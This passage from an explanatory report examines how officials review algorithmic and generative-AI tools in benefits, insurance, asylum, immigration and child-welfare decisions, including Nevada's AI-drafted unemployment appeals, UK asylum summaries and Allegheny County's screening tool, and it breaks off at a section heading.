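naviHealth told STAT that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions, only as a guide for providers and families. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company explains who does decide. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, work with patients and nursing homes. They may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, for an individual review.

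In principle, this is a real safeguard, because refusing care takes two people and approving it takes only one. How well it works depends partly on how much time the medical directors have. There are about 16 coordinators for each medical director. If every coordinator referred one case a day, a medical director would have about 26 minutes per case. With three referrals each, that would fall to about 9 minutes. UnitedHealth's description also doesn't cover how coordinators choose which cases to refer. A coordinator with a 1% target has a reason to refer a patient once the predicted date arrives, even if she would otherwise have approved another week.

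The lawsuit over nH Predict, filed in November 2023, may establish whether that happened. The surviving claims are for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to disclose how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth had argued that much of this was irrelevant. The court did not decide whether the tool had replaced physicians' judgment.

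The same order cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase suggests that the arrangement changed decisions, but it does not isolate the tool's effect, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures.

The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of denials were overturned when patients appealed. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the 90% error rate that many reports of the case attribute to nH Predict to this allegation. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, or about 2 in every 1,000 denials, and nobody knows how many of the other 998 were wrong.

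The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on rates filed with regulators. The plaintiffs object that the deadline for doing so had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

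### Quotas without an algorithm

Quotas limit the time for review even where no tool recommends an answer. Since 2007, the US Social Security Administration has expected the judges who hear disability benefit appeals to decide 500 to 700 cases a year. In October 2018, the Justice Department began requiring immigration judges to complete 700 cases a year for a satisfactory rating, a requirement it suspended in 2021. A judge who works 1,800 hours a year has about 3.6 hours per case at 500 cases and 2.6 hours at 700. In that time, she has to read a file that can run to hundreds of pages, hold a hearing and reach a decision.

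The disability judges' union sued over the target, arguing that it pushed judges towards granting benefits because a grant takes less work than a refusal that the claimant may appeal. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 2015, treating it as a dispute about working conditions. The union's reasoning is plausible, since people short of time tend to choose the option that takes less work.

The immigration judges' quota came with a quality standard, which required each judge to have fewer than 15% of their appealed decisions sent back by higher authorities. This gives judges some reason to take care, but it covers only errors that somebody appeals, and immigrants without a lawyer may not know how to appeal.

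A tool changes the effect of a quota in two ways. First, it makes hurried people err alike. Judges working without a tool have to produce their own answers, so they make different mistakes. When a tool recommends an answer, accepting it takes the least work, so hurried reviewers all repeat the tool's mistakes. Second, a tool makes much higher quotas possible, because a reviewer can approve 60 recommendations a day without causing a backlog or visibly poor decisions. A manager who demanded 60 written, reasoned decisions a day would soon have one or the other, because nobody could write that many.

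### One click to accept, written reasons to refuse

Disagreeing with a tool often takes more work than agreeing with it. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases immigration officials should act on, including for removal from the country. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it under freedom of information law, and The Guardian reported on them in November 2024. Officials have to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but they can accept one by clicking a button, without giving a reason.

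The Home Office replied that the tool follows fixed rules to prioritise work, and that an official reviews every recommendation. Even if both statements are true, the design can still discourage officials from disagreeing with the tool. Measuring how strongly it does so would require override rates, ideally for cases where the tool was wrong.

Time spent on overrides reduces the time left for reading cases. Suppose the reviewer with 60 cases a day finds that the tool is wrong in 6 of them, and each override takes 21 minutes of writing and waiting for a supervisor. The 6 overrides take 126 minutes, which leaves her 294 minutes for reading and cuts her time per case from 7 minutes to 4.9. A colleague who finds no errors keeps the full 7 minutes per case and may look more productive.

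Asking officials to explain why they overrode a tool discourages them from doing so out of prejudice or as a favour, and it shows the agency where the tool goes wrong. But an official can also accept a recommendation out of prejudice, and the Home Office's design would leave no explanation of that. An agency could ask for a short reason whether officials accept or override a recommendation, or give them extra time for each override so that it doesn't count against their targets.

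### The case for targets

Long waits also harm people. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that about 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability appeal. Some would have lost their appeals, and many would have died anyway, but those who were entitled to the money never got to use it. Similarly, a hospice doctor who spends an extra day on one patient's file may be keeping another patient from care.

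Careful review without more staff makes waits longer. If 60 claims arrive each day and the only reviewer spends 30 minutes on each, she decides 14 and adds 46 to the queue. After 100 working days, 4,600 people are waiting. To read every file properly, the agency would need more than four times as many reviewers. Without a target, some officials might also work slowly for no good reason, which would make claimants wait even longer.

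Little direct evidence shows which targets still let people review a tool's advice properly, but the targets in these cases rewarded different things. The judges' quotas counted a decision whichever way it went, so a judge who disagreed with the government lost no credit for that decision. naviHealth's target counted against staff whose patients stayed longer than the tool predicted, even when the patients needed the extra time. More time per case would not have removed that pressure. A target based on a sample of cases that other officials decide afresh would at least reward correct decisions, though the agency would have to pay for the second review.

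An agency can also give reviewers more time for recommended refusals than for recommended grants. Cigna says that PxDx lets it pay correctly coded claims automatically, and few patients would object to that. Suppose the tool recommends granting 46 of the reviewer's 60 claims and refusing 14. If she spends one minute on each grant, she has almost 27 minutes for each refusal, close to the time a real reading takes, and still clears her 60 cases. But she will let through most of the claims the tool wrongly grants. A wrongly granted blood test costs the insurer $350. If the claim is for a weekly benefit, the agency may later demand the money back from someone who has already spent it.

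## Generative AI that drafts benefit and appeal decisions

Having to write reasons used to limit the quotas agencies could set for officials, because nobody can write 60 reasoned decisions a day. Language models can, and agencies now use them in unemployment appeals, asylum claims and immigration applications, where officials have to read long files and explain their conclusions.

### From transcript to signed decision

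Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) worked with Google on a system for appeals about unemployment benefits. An official called a referee hears both sides by video. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* and Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, the case then goes through four steps:

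1. The system takes in a transcript of the hearing and the documents in the file.
2. It searches a database of unemployment law and past appeals for material that bears on the case.
3. A language model writes a recommended decision to approve, deny or modify the claim, with its analysis.
4. The referee checks the draft and signs it if she agrees. If she disagrees, she revises it and DETR investigates the discrepancy.

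Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation. A language model relying only on its training may invent a statute, so the system gives it the actual text. Gizmodo cites a Yale and Stanford study in which legal research tools of this kind still gave wrong or misleading answers to 17–33% of questions. Those tools date from 2024 or earlier, and models have improved a lot since. But a better model doesn't help if the search misses the relevant rule or nobody has added the payslips to the file.

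Agencies use language models for three different jobs, shown here on an appeal by Nora, the cleaner with two paydays in one month:

| What the model writes | What happens in Nora's appeal |
|---|---|
| A summary of the evidence | The official reads two pages about her hearing, then decides |
| Reasons for an outcome the official has chosen | The official decides to refuse and asks for a draft explaining why |
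| An outcome with reasons | The official opens a finished refusal |

Having a model draft the reasons for a decision can remove a check on that decision, even though this looks like the safest of these uses because the official has already decided. An official who tries to explain in writing why €1,200 is Nora's normal monthly income may find that she can't, and change her mind. If she asks a model instead, it can write smooth reasons for either a refusal or a grant, so she may not notice the problem.

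### Why a draft is harder to doubt than a score

The Dutch tax officials who received a risk score without an explanation knew that the explanation was missing. An AI-drafted decision, by contrast, comes with findings of fact, the relevant law and a conclusion. Claimants, courts and auditors normally read such reasons as a sign that an official has thought about the case. But when a model writes them, a referee who signs after 30 seconds can issue the same document as one who spent an hour on the file.

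Courts may then let the error stand. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgment on the facts for the referee's. A judge could presumably still reject a finding with no evidence behind it, but it would be much harder to overturn one that relied on the wrong witness when two conflicted. Courts have good reason to defer to a referee who heard the witnesses, but the model that drafted the finding had only a transcript.

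Summaries can also leave out facts that matter, which is harder to notice. Suppose Nora says 40 minutes into her hearing that her employer pays her every four weeks, so two paydays fell in the same month. The summary reads: "The claimant confirmed that she received €1,200 in March." An official who checks that sentence against the transcript will find that it is accurate. To discover that Nora's explanation is missing, the official would have to read the whole transcript, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

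### Nevada's backlog and its contract

When DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, took over in 2023, more than 40,000 appeals were waiting. When Gizmodo wrote about the planned system in 2024, he put the backlog at fewer than 5,000, though *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (Edelman, 2024) gives 10,000 for that summer. By either figure, DETR cleared most of the backlog before the system was in use.

The state approved the contract in August 2024. Gizmodo put its value at $1 million and Edelman at about $1.38 million. DETR expected to launch the system within months, but it was not as accurate as the agency wanted. By March 2026 the total price had reached $2.6 million, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. In tests on old appeals, the system had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all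 the documents. Sewell said DETR had fixed both problems, and that teaching the system to rule accurately was taking "a lot longer than we thought".

Old appeals are a sensible test because DETR already has a ruling on each from a referee who never saw a draft. The contract required a 90% success rate, meaning state workers had to judge nine out of ten decisions correct. That would still leave referees to catch 1,000 wrong drafts in every 10,000 appeals. As with fraud scores, a high overall percentage can be misleading. A more useful figure would be the share of people entitled to benefits whom the system would have turned down.

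### Hours to minutes, or four times faster?

DETR and its officials have described the time saved in several ways:

| Date of claim | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 3 hours on average | 5 minutes |
| May 2025 | Hours | 2 minutes for the draft, 3–5 minutes for review |
| 2025 award entry | Days or weeks | Minutes to prepare a decision, "up to 75%" off the response time |
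| March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes for the draft, 10–30 minutes for review |

The earliest claim comes from Carl Stanfield, then DETR's IT administrator. Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases* quotes him calling the saving "pretty phenomenal". Cutting three hours to five minutes would make the work 36 times faster. But the state told Route Fifty that the process had become four times faster, which matches the 75% figure in Nevada DETR's award entry, *Transforming Public Service*. These figures may measure different things, since a referee's working time is only part of a claimant's wait.

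The March 2026 figures are the most believable because they include a realistic review. A three-hour case would take 15 to 35 minutes, which is 5 to 12 times faster, but a 10-minute case would take longer than before. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in the same newspaper, The Nevada Independent, likewise points out that simple cases gain almost nothing.

The system cannot shorten the hearing itself. Suppose a hearing lasts one hour and the decision used to take three hours to write. If drafting and review now take 35 minutes, the referee spends 95 minutes on each case instead of 240 and can handle about two and a half times as many. If the decision used to take 15 minutes to write, the system saves her no time.

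Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the savings only happen "if the review is very cursory". That is too strong for complex cases, where a referee can save hours of research and typing and still spend half an hour on review. But it is a fair criticism of the three-to-five-minute reviews that Stanfield described in 2025. He also said that a hearing can last up to five hours, and nobody can check a draft against a transcript of that length in five minutes, so the referee would have to rely on memory. Stanfield answered that referees had taken part in the hearing and knew what to look for. This is a real safeguard, but it weakens with time, and referees have up to 30 days to issue a decision.

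DETR also claimed two results before it launched the system. In 2025 Stanfield and the award entry both described the savings as achieved, and the entry listed case consistency as "significantly improved". But in March 2026 DETR was still preparing to launch the system within weeks, so the earlier claims can describe tests at most.

DETR does not appear to have published any results since the launch, so it is unclear how accurate the drafts are in live cases, how long referees spend on them or how often referees disagree with them. Skip Daly, a state senator who opposes the project, worries about what will change over time: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

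### Asylum summaries in Britain

The UK Home Office published an evaluation of two AI tools before extending them to all asylum caseworkers. One, Asylum Case Summarisation, condenses interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises official information about conditions in a claimant's country.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers in the pilots who had the summaries went through transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. This implies that the time fell from about 72 minutes to 49. The search tool saved another 37 minutes per case. Quality checks on a sample of decisions found similar results with and without each tool. The trials were small, and participants logged their own cases.

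But technical specialists had checked the summaries before any caseworker saw them, and had removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The finding about decision quality therefore applies only to summaries that passed this check. Applying it to unchecked summaries would be a mistake similar to the one HMRC made when it used a pilot that included the payroll check to justify a rollout without it.

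The summarising tool went live on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, the minister had cited the pilot when an MP asked about error rates (Norris 2026, *Asylum*). In a second answer, also titled *Asylum* (2026), he said that the approach to evaluating the live tool was still "being set out". He also said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. However, Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the transcript.

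Figures on the live tool come from freedom of information responses. Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, obtained many of them. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that specialists checked 203 summaries after the rollout. 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Specialists then reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 failed again. In total, 22% of the sample failed by the first count and 15% by the second, compared with 9% in the pilot.

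The comparison is rough because the Home Office changed the test. In the pilot, a summary could be rejected for missing information. Specialists now fail a summary if it has a low score for factual consistency or is not useful for getting to know the case. They also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score for this does not fail the summary. A summary like Nora's, which was accurate but left out the four-weekly pay, could pass.

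According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Illingworth estimates from the Home Office's monthly caseload that there were about 70,000 summaries in total, which gives the same share. If that estimate is right and the sample was typical, between 10,000 and 16,000 summaries would have failed. Yet caseworkers sent only seven reports in four months to the inbox for reporting problems. The Home Office cannot tell from that number how many caseworkers missed a bad summary and how many noticed one but relied on the transcript and did not report it.

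Caseworkers also had trouble tracing statements in the summary back to the transcript, because the pilot version did not show where each one came from. The designers had left this out to keep the tool simple. Adding page references would make errors much easier to catch, but would not help caseworkers notice what the summary omits.

Claimants know what they said, so they could immediately spot many omissions in the summary. They can correct the record of their interview, but they do not see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them it has used AI on their claim. A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that the tools were probably unlawful, partly because people cannot correct mistakes about themselves.

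The Home Office says the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information. It has promised updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). These should show whether newer models reduce the errors. Open Rights Group identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the failure rate reflects the model the Home Office uses rather than what AI can now do.

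### A Canadian refusal that an officer had verified

In February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a researcher at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing (Powell, 2026). The department said her job duties did not match the experience she claimed. The duties it cited included wiring control circuits and building robot panels, according to Peoples Gazette (2026).

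The department disclosed that it had used generative AI but said that an officer had verified all generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to a Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. Adé's lawyer believes the software invented the duties. Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, suggests that the department used the wrong occupation code, so the model may have accurately described the duties of a different occupation.

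On either explanation the officer's check failed, because anyone who compared the duties with Adé's file should have seen that the duties were wrong. The department's statement that AI did not recommend a decision may also be true, since an officer who believes that an applicant for a scientific job builds robot panels would refuse the application without needing a recommendation.

One refusal shows that this can happen, but not how often. Applicants also sometimes suspect that an agency used AI to decide their case when it did not. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* describes a man who argued that AI had helped refuse his work permit through Chinook, a processing tool. Canada's immigration department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, does not use AI to make decisions and makes no recommendations.

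In November 2026, a Canadian judge found that an adjudicator had relied on a "phantom" citation when removing a man's refugee status (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*). Language models are known for inventing citations, but people also copy wrong ones, so the citation alone does not prove that AI wrote the decision.

Canada now sends applicants the officer's decision notes with a refusal letter (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, *Explaining application refusals*, 2025). Notes like these help people find mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence of what the officer considered if software wrote them.

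### What agencies hope to gain

A late decision can cause someone entitled to benefits to miss rent. Nevada DETR argues that faster drafts will get money to eligible people sooner and leave referees more time to judge whether witnesses are credible. Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that the system could be worthwhile if claimants get paid faster, the agency watches for invented content and referees have time for a thorough review. She thinks agencies should use such tools only after establishing that the tools do at least as well as a person. To apply that standard, DETR would also need to know how often referees make mistakes without the system.

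DETR expects more consistent decisions too, since every draft is based on the same law and past appeals. This should help when two referees would otherwise read the same rule differently. But if referees have wrongly refused a certain kind of claim for years, those past appeals include the wrong refusals, and the model may repeat them.

New referees could benefit most from the system, which Stanfield calls "somewhat of a training tool" because it can find laws a referee has never seen. But referees who don't know a law are also the least able to tell whether it is the right one for the case.

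### Counting the edits that matter

None of the caseworkers the Home Office interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. But people cannot easily tell how a fact they never read would have affected their decision. An agency can learn more by keeping each draft and comparing it with the decision the official signed.

An agency that uses AI to draft decisions should count referees' changes to the wording separately from their changes to the facts or the outcome. Suppose a system drafts 1,000 decisions and 100 have the wrong outcome. Referees edit 600 drafts, but in 560 they only improve the wording, in 30 they correct a fact without changing the outcome, and in 10 they change the outcome. The agency could truthfully report that referees revise 60% of drafts, even though at least 90 people would still get the wrong decision.

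DETR has said it will investigate every case where a referee disagrees with the system, so it should already have a record of those disagreements. It would also need to reassure referees that it is investigating the draft, not them.

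## How frontline workers use algorithmic tools

Researchers use case logs, interviews and observation to learn what officials actually do with a tool, since an agency's description covers only what they may do with it. Logs cover thousands of decisions and show how often officials departed from the tool's advice, but not why. In interviews, officials can explain their reasons, but they may not know that a score influenced them, or may not want to admit it. Observers can see whether officials read the file before or after the score, but can watch only a handful of people, who may behave differently when watched.

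### Poland's profiles

Counsellors in Poland had formal authority to override the algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, called profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska studied the system in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, using interviews with staff and unemployed people along with the ministry's manual and statistics. The software scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and education, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. About a third of unemployed people were assigned the third profile, which shut them out of the regular support programmes, and they could not appeal.

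Almost half of counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, but they changed only 0.58% of all profiles. A 2026 review by Putri and Syahrina, *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, gives a less precise figure of under 4%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the reluctance partly to the written justification required for each change, which took time to write and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning that it registered every change.

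Counsellors had little time to form their own view. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the sixteen questions. The following year 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. There were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor in 2014, and one short-staffed office was conducting 60 to 70 interviews a day.

The interviews show that counsellors had considerable influence, which they used before the software calculated anything. Someone who read only the logs would miss this and conclude that the software decided nearly every case.

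### Choosing the answers

The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of possible answers, so that people could not pick the ones that would get them more help. Counsellors therefore asked an open question, listened, and ticked the boxes themselves.

One question, about what made it hard for the person to take up work, had 22 possible answers, and none of them was homelessness or a criminal record. If a homeless man's only problem seemed to be that he had no address, one counsellor ticked "too much competition". If he was dirty, she ticked a lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation. Another counsellor kept asking until she found a listed reason that also applied, such as poor health. Staff also said they made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score.

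Counsellors had to make similar choices in more ordinary cases. A man might be willing to work abroad if the pay was good enough, and the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as willing. Counsellors skipped some questions because they thought they already knew the answer.

The override rate does not include cases in which a counsellor shaped the profile by choosing the questionnaire answers. A counsellor who has done this has less reason to change the result, and the profile is then recorded as the product of a formula. For the unemployed person this could be worse than an open override, because he could not see which boxes she had ticked. One man the researchers interviewed did not know that he had a profile. The ministry had promoted the tool as an objective replacement for counsellors' subjective assessments, but much of the subjectivity remained in how they filled in the questionnaire.

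Counsellors also used the profile to justify how they spent their time. One called the third profile "a big plus" because she did not have to take care of the people in it. She and her colleagues saw some of them only twice a year, but met people in the second profile as often as once a week. Critics had accused the old system of favouring the easiest cases too, so staff may well have neglected the same people without the tool, but with it they could cite an official category as the reason.

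Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* (2025) returned to the Polish system with a mixed-methods study of how well frontline staff can oversee such tools. She argues that earlier research focused on people's cognitive limitations, such as automation bias, and neglected the setting in which they work. She identifies four kinds of factors that affect oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The earlier findings suggest examples of each. Counsellors had few programmes to offer, so a better profile often brought no extra help. They also had high caseloads and little training in when to override the software, which warned them that it was recording their changes. Teaching them about automation bias would not have changed most of these conditions.

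### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which reports the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored reports from 1 to 20 to help them decide. One of its two models predicts whether the county will place the child in foster care within two years if it investigates, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again within two years if it doesn't. Workers see the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. When the foster-care score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", although workers can still skip it with a supervisor's approval.

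The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros for families that did have a history, so workers had seen wrong scores, though most were close to the right ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a test that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. Using 11,802 reports in which workers had a choice, they recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

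Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. Since the displayed scores were similar, the workers must have been responding to something else. Caution alone does not explain the difference, because after investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

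Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with these scores about as often as families with correct ones. At the top, they investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled by mistake, so they noticed some of the mistakes. Some of the wrongly labelled families would have been investigated even without the label, because a family that just misses it still has a high score.

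After the tool was introduced, workers still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose different ones. Among reports that a correctly calculated score would have labeled mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Workers considered the score but did not always follow it, which is roughly how a decision-support tool is supposed to be used.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons, though a study of past decisions cannot separate them. Workers heard the call itself and had the access and time to check the county's records, which still showed the history missing from the score. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool did not explain its scores, and the researchers are unsure whether that helped. An explanation might have exposed the zeros, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

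### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone. They compared workers' decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a simulated policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more, and also observed and interviewed workers. Shortly before the paper came out, the county told them that some of their data contained errors and sent a new data set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the numbers in an *Extended Analysis*:

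| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more children of both races, which can widen a gap by itself. But it would also have made Black children 36% more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 16% when workers decided. The workers' judgment therefore narrowed the gap relative to full automation. However, the county never adopted full automation, and the gap hardly changed compared with the workers' own earlier decisions.

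Other researchers have studied that second comparison more closely. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities when the tool was introduced, but Rittenhouse (2026) found that its introduction reduced the gap between Black and white children, both in investigations and in removals from home. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, also found less disparity among low-risk children when workers had a tool. These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because a score can improve workers' decisions even if workers using it do better than the score would alone.

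It is unclear whether workers using the tool predicted better than the tool alone. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate by 4.5 percentage points. With the corrected data, workers using the tool were more accurate by 2 points, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was better. The measure was also doubtful because the decisions affect the outcomes. A child whom nobody investigates is unlikely to enter foster care, whatever is happening at home.

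Workers narrowed the gap by looking at the whole case, not necessarily because they were thinking about race. One worker, quoted in a GroupLens blog post about the study (2022), checked a family's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. A prison term ten years ago, the worker said, "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The first version of the tool predicted risk using criminal history and use of public assistance. If Black families have more such records, a worker who disregards the old ones will narrow the gap without intending to.

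### Why hotline workers discounted the score

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) visited the hotline office twice to find out how workers used the score. They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, and asked them to think aloud. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, of which 7 reached the point where a screener ran the tool and made a recommendation.

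They found that four things influenced how far workers relied on the score: what workers knew about a case that the model did not capture, their beliefs about what the tool was good at compared with themselves, pressure from the organisation about using it, and their awareness that its predictions did not match the question they had to answer. Suppose a father in a custody dispute phones the hotline about his ex-wife every few months. A model that predicts further reports can correctly give the child a high score even when a screener who hears nothing worrying in the call is right not to send anyone.

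After five years of use, the tool still caused tension, and many workers saw it as a missed opportunity to complement their own abilities. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes it as ironic that a tool meant to improve decisions had made them more complicated and left call screeners to reduce the tool's bias.

The Allegheny supervisors made 14 decisions in an hour and a half of observation, or about one every six minutes. That isn't much longer than a Polish profiling interview, but before a supervisor saw a case, a screener had already taken the call, searched the records and written a report. We therefore learn little from the time spent on a final decision unless we also know how much work someone did beforehand.

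The order of the work may have changed too. Cheng and colleagues describe screeners who made a recommendation and then ran the tool, at least in the version used until November 2018. Kawakami and colleagues describe screeners who ran the tool first and used the score in their recommendation. If both descriptions are exact, screeners kept the same formal role but began seeing the score before making a recommendation, which is the kind of small change that can lead to automation creep.

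### Judges and paralegals

Judges have more independence than almost any caseworker, so their decisions might be the hardest to automate. American courts introduced risk scores for deciding whom to hold before trial, and expected the number of people in jail to fall sharply. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research showing that it fell much less than hoped or not at all, largely because judges differed widely in how closely they followed the scores.

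Officials who override a tool do not always improve its decisions. A study of bail in Kentucky by Alex Albright found that judges more often overrode low and moderate risk scores when the defendant was Black. According to Cheng and colleagues, judges' decisions with the tool were more racially unequal than both the decisions judges had made before and the tool's recommendations. In Allegheny County, by contrast, human judgment narrowed the tool's racial gap.

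Maryland's judges also received faulty advice, like the hotline workers, but there the cause was people miscalculating the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to go along with ones that were too low for violent offences. Hotline workers tended to do the opposite, noticing scores that were too low more readily than scores that were too high.

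Since 2010, courts in Spain's Basque Country have used a scale that predicts serious violence by a partner. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret its results and sometimes followed them uncritically. Judges may not know what a high score means, even when they are legally free to disagree with it.

Paralegals at a Dutch court used a system that helped them prepare cases before hearings. In a study that Putri and Syahrina summarise, the paralegals correctly anticipated the judge's decision 67% of the time without the system and only 48% of the time with it. Putri and Syahrina still class the system as mostly enabling officials' discretion, because paralegals could check its suggestions and judges could ignore the draft.

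### Other employment and welfare offices

Employment offices vary almost as much as judges do in how they use algorithmic tools. Staff at Sweden's public employment service formally make the final decision, but the agency strongly restricts departures from the algorithm's recommendation. Officials there described themselves as operators of the system. Counsellors in Portugal kept much more discretion, and their tool was immature, poorly integrated into their work and dependent on data from 2009 and 2010. They sometimes accepted its result only to satisfy a requirement or to justify a decision.

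Case records can make it look as if a worker followed a tool when she had already made her decision. If a counsellor decides to offer someone training and then finds that the tool recommends it too, the file suggests she followed its recommendation. If the tool recommends something else, she may leave that out of her reasons. She keeps control of the decision, but the person affected gets a misleading account of how she made it.

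Child-welfare caseworkers elsewhere in the United States had to score children's needs for an algorithm that helped set payments to foster parents, and some manipulated the scores to raise the payments. In the same study, 80% of practitioners said the algorithm contradicted their expertise. Some of the higher payments may have gone to families who needed them, but once caseworkers adjust the scores, the agency can no longer trust its records of what children need.

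### Working conditions and the response to a tool

The override rate can be equally low whether officials defer to a tool or get round it:

| What officials do | Example | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the output | Swedish employment staff | Few overrides |
| Choose inputs to get a result | US foster-care caseworkers | Few overrides |
| Cite the output for a decision already made | Portuguese counsellors | Agreement when it suits them |
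| Quietly disregard the output | Judges who ignore risk scores | Disagreement without reasons, or nothing |
| Openly override it | Allegheny supervisors | Overrides with approval |

These studies cover few offices and use different methods, so they can only suggest which working conditions lead to which behaviour. Officials mostly follow the tool's output when they have a few minutes per case, disagreeing takes extra work, and their superiors can see that they disagreed. They change the inputs when overriding the output is difficult but they still fill in the form themselves, as in Poland. They seem to quietly disregard a score only when nobody requires them to respond to it and they find the tool useless or irrelevant. Using a tool as justification makes sense for officials who have discretion but expect to have to defend their decisions.

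Open disagreement was most common in Allegheny County, even though the county required a supervisor's approval for it. Workers had information from the call and a colleague's written report, and the county had introduced the tool as an aid. Supervisors left about a third of the "mandatory" reports uninvestigated. Workers still disagreed with the score after five years, which is good evidence that automation creep is not inevitable, even where a tool covers most cases and uses a label as strong as "mandatory".

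This resistance could still fade. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived, who never learned to screen calls without a score, would catch the same errors. The ethnographic project AUTO-WELF reports that many caseworkers in European welfare services feel they are losing their specialist knowledge as automated systems arrive, while taking on extra tasks and stress. An agency could lose its ability to catch wrong scores as its experienced staff retire, even if its tool, approval rule and caseload stay the same.

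## Experiments on whether reviewers correct the tool

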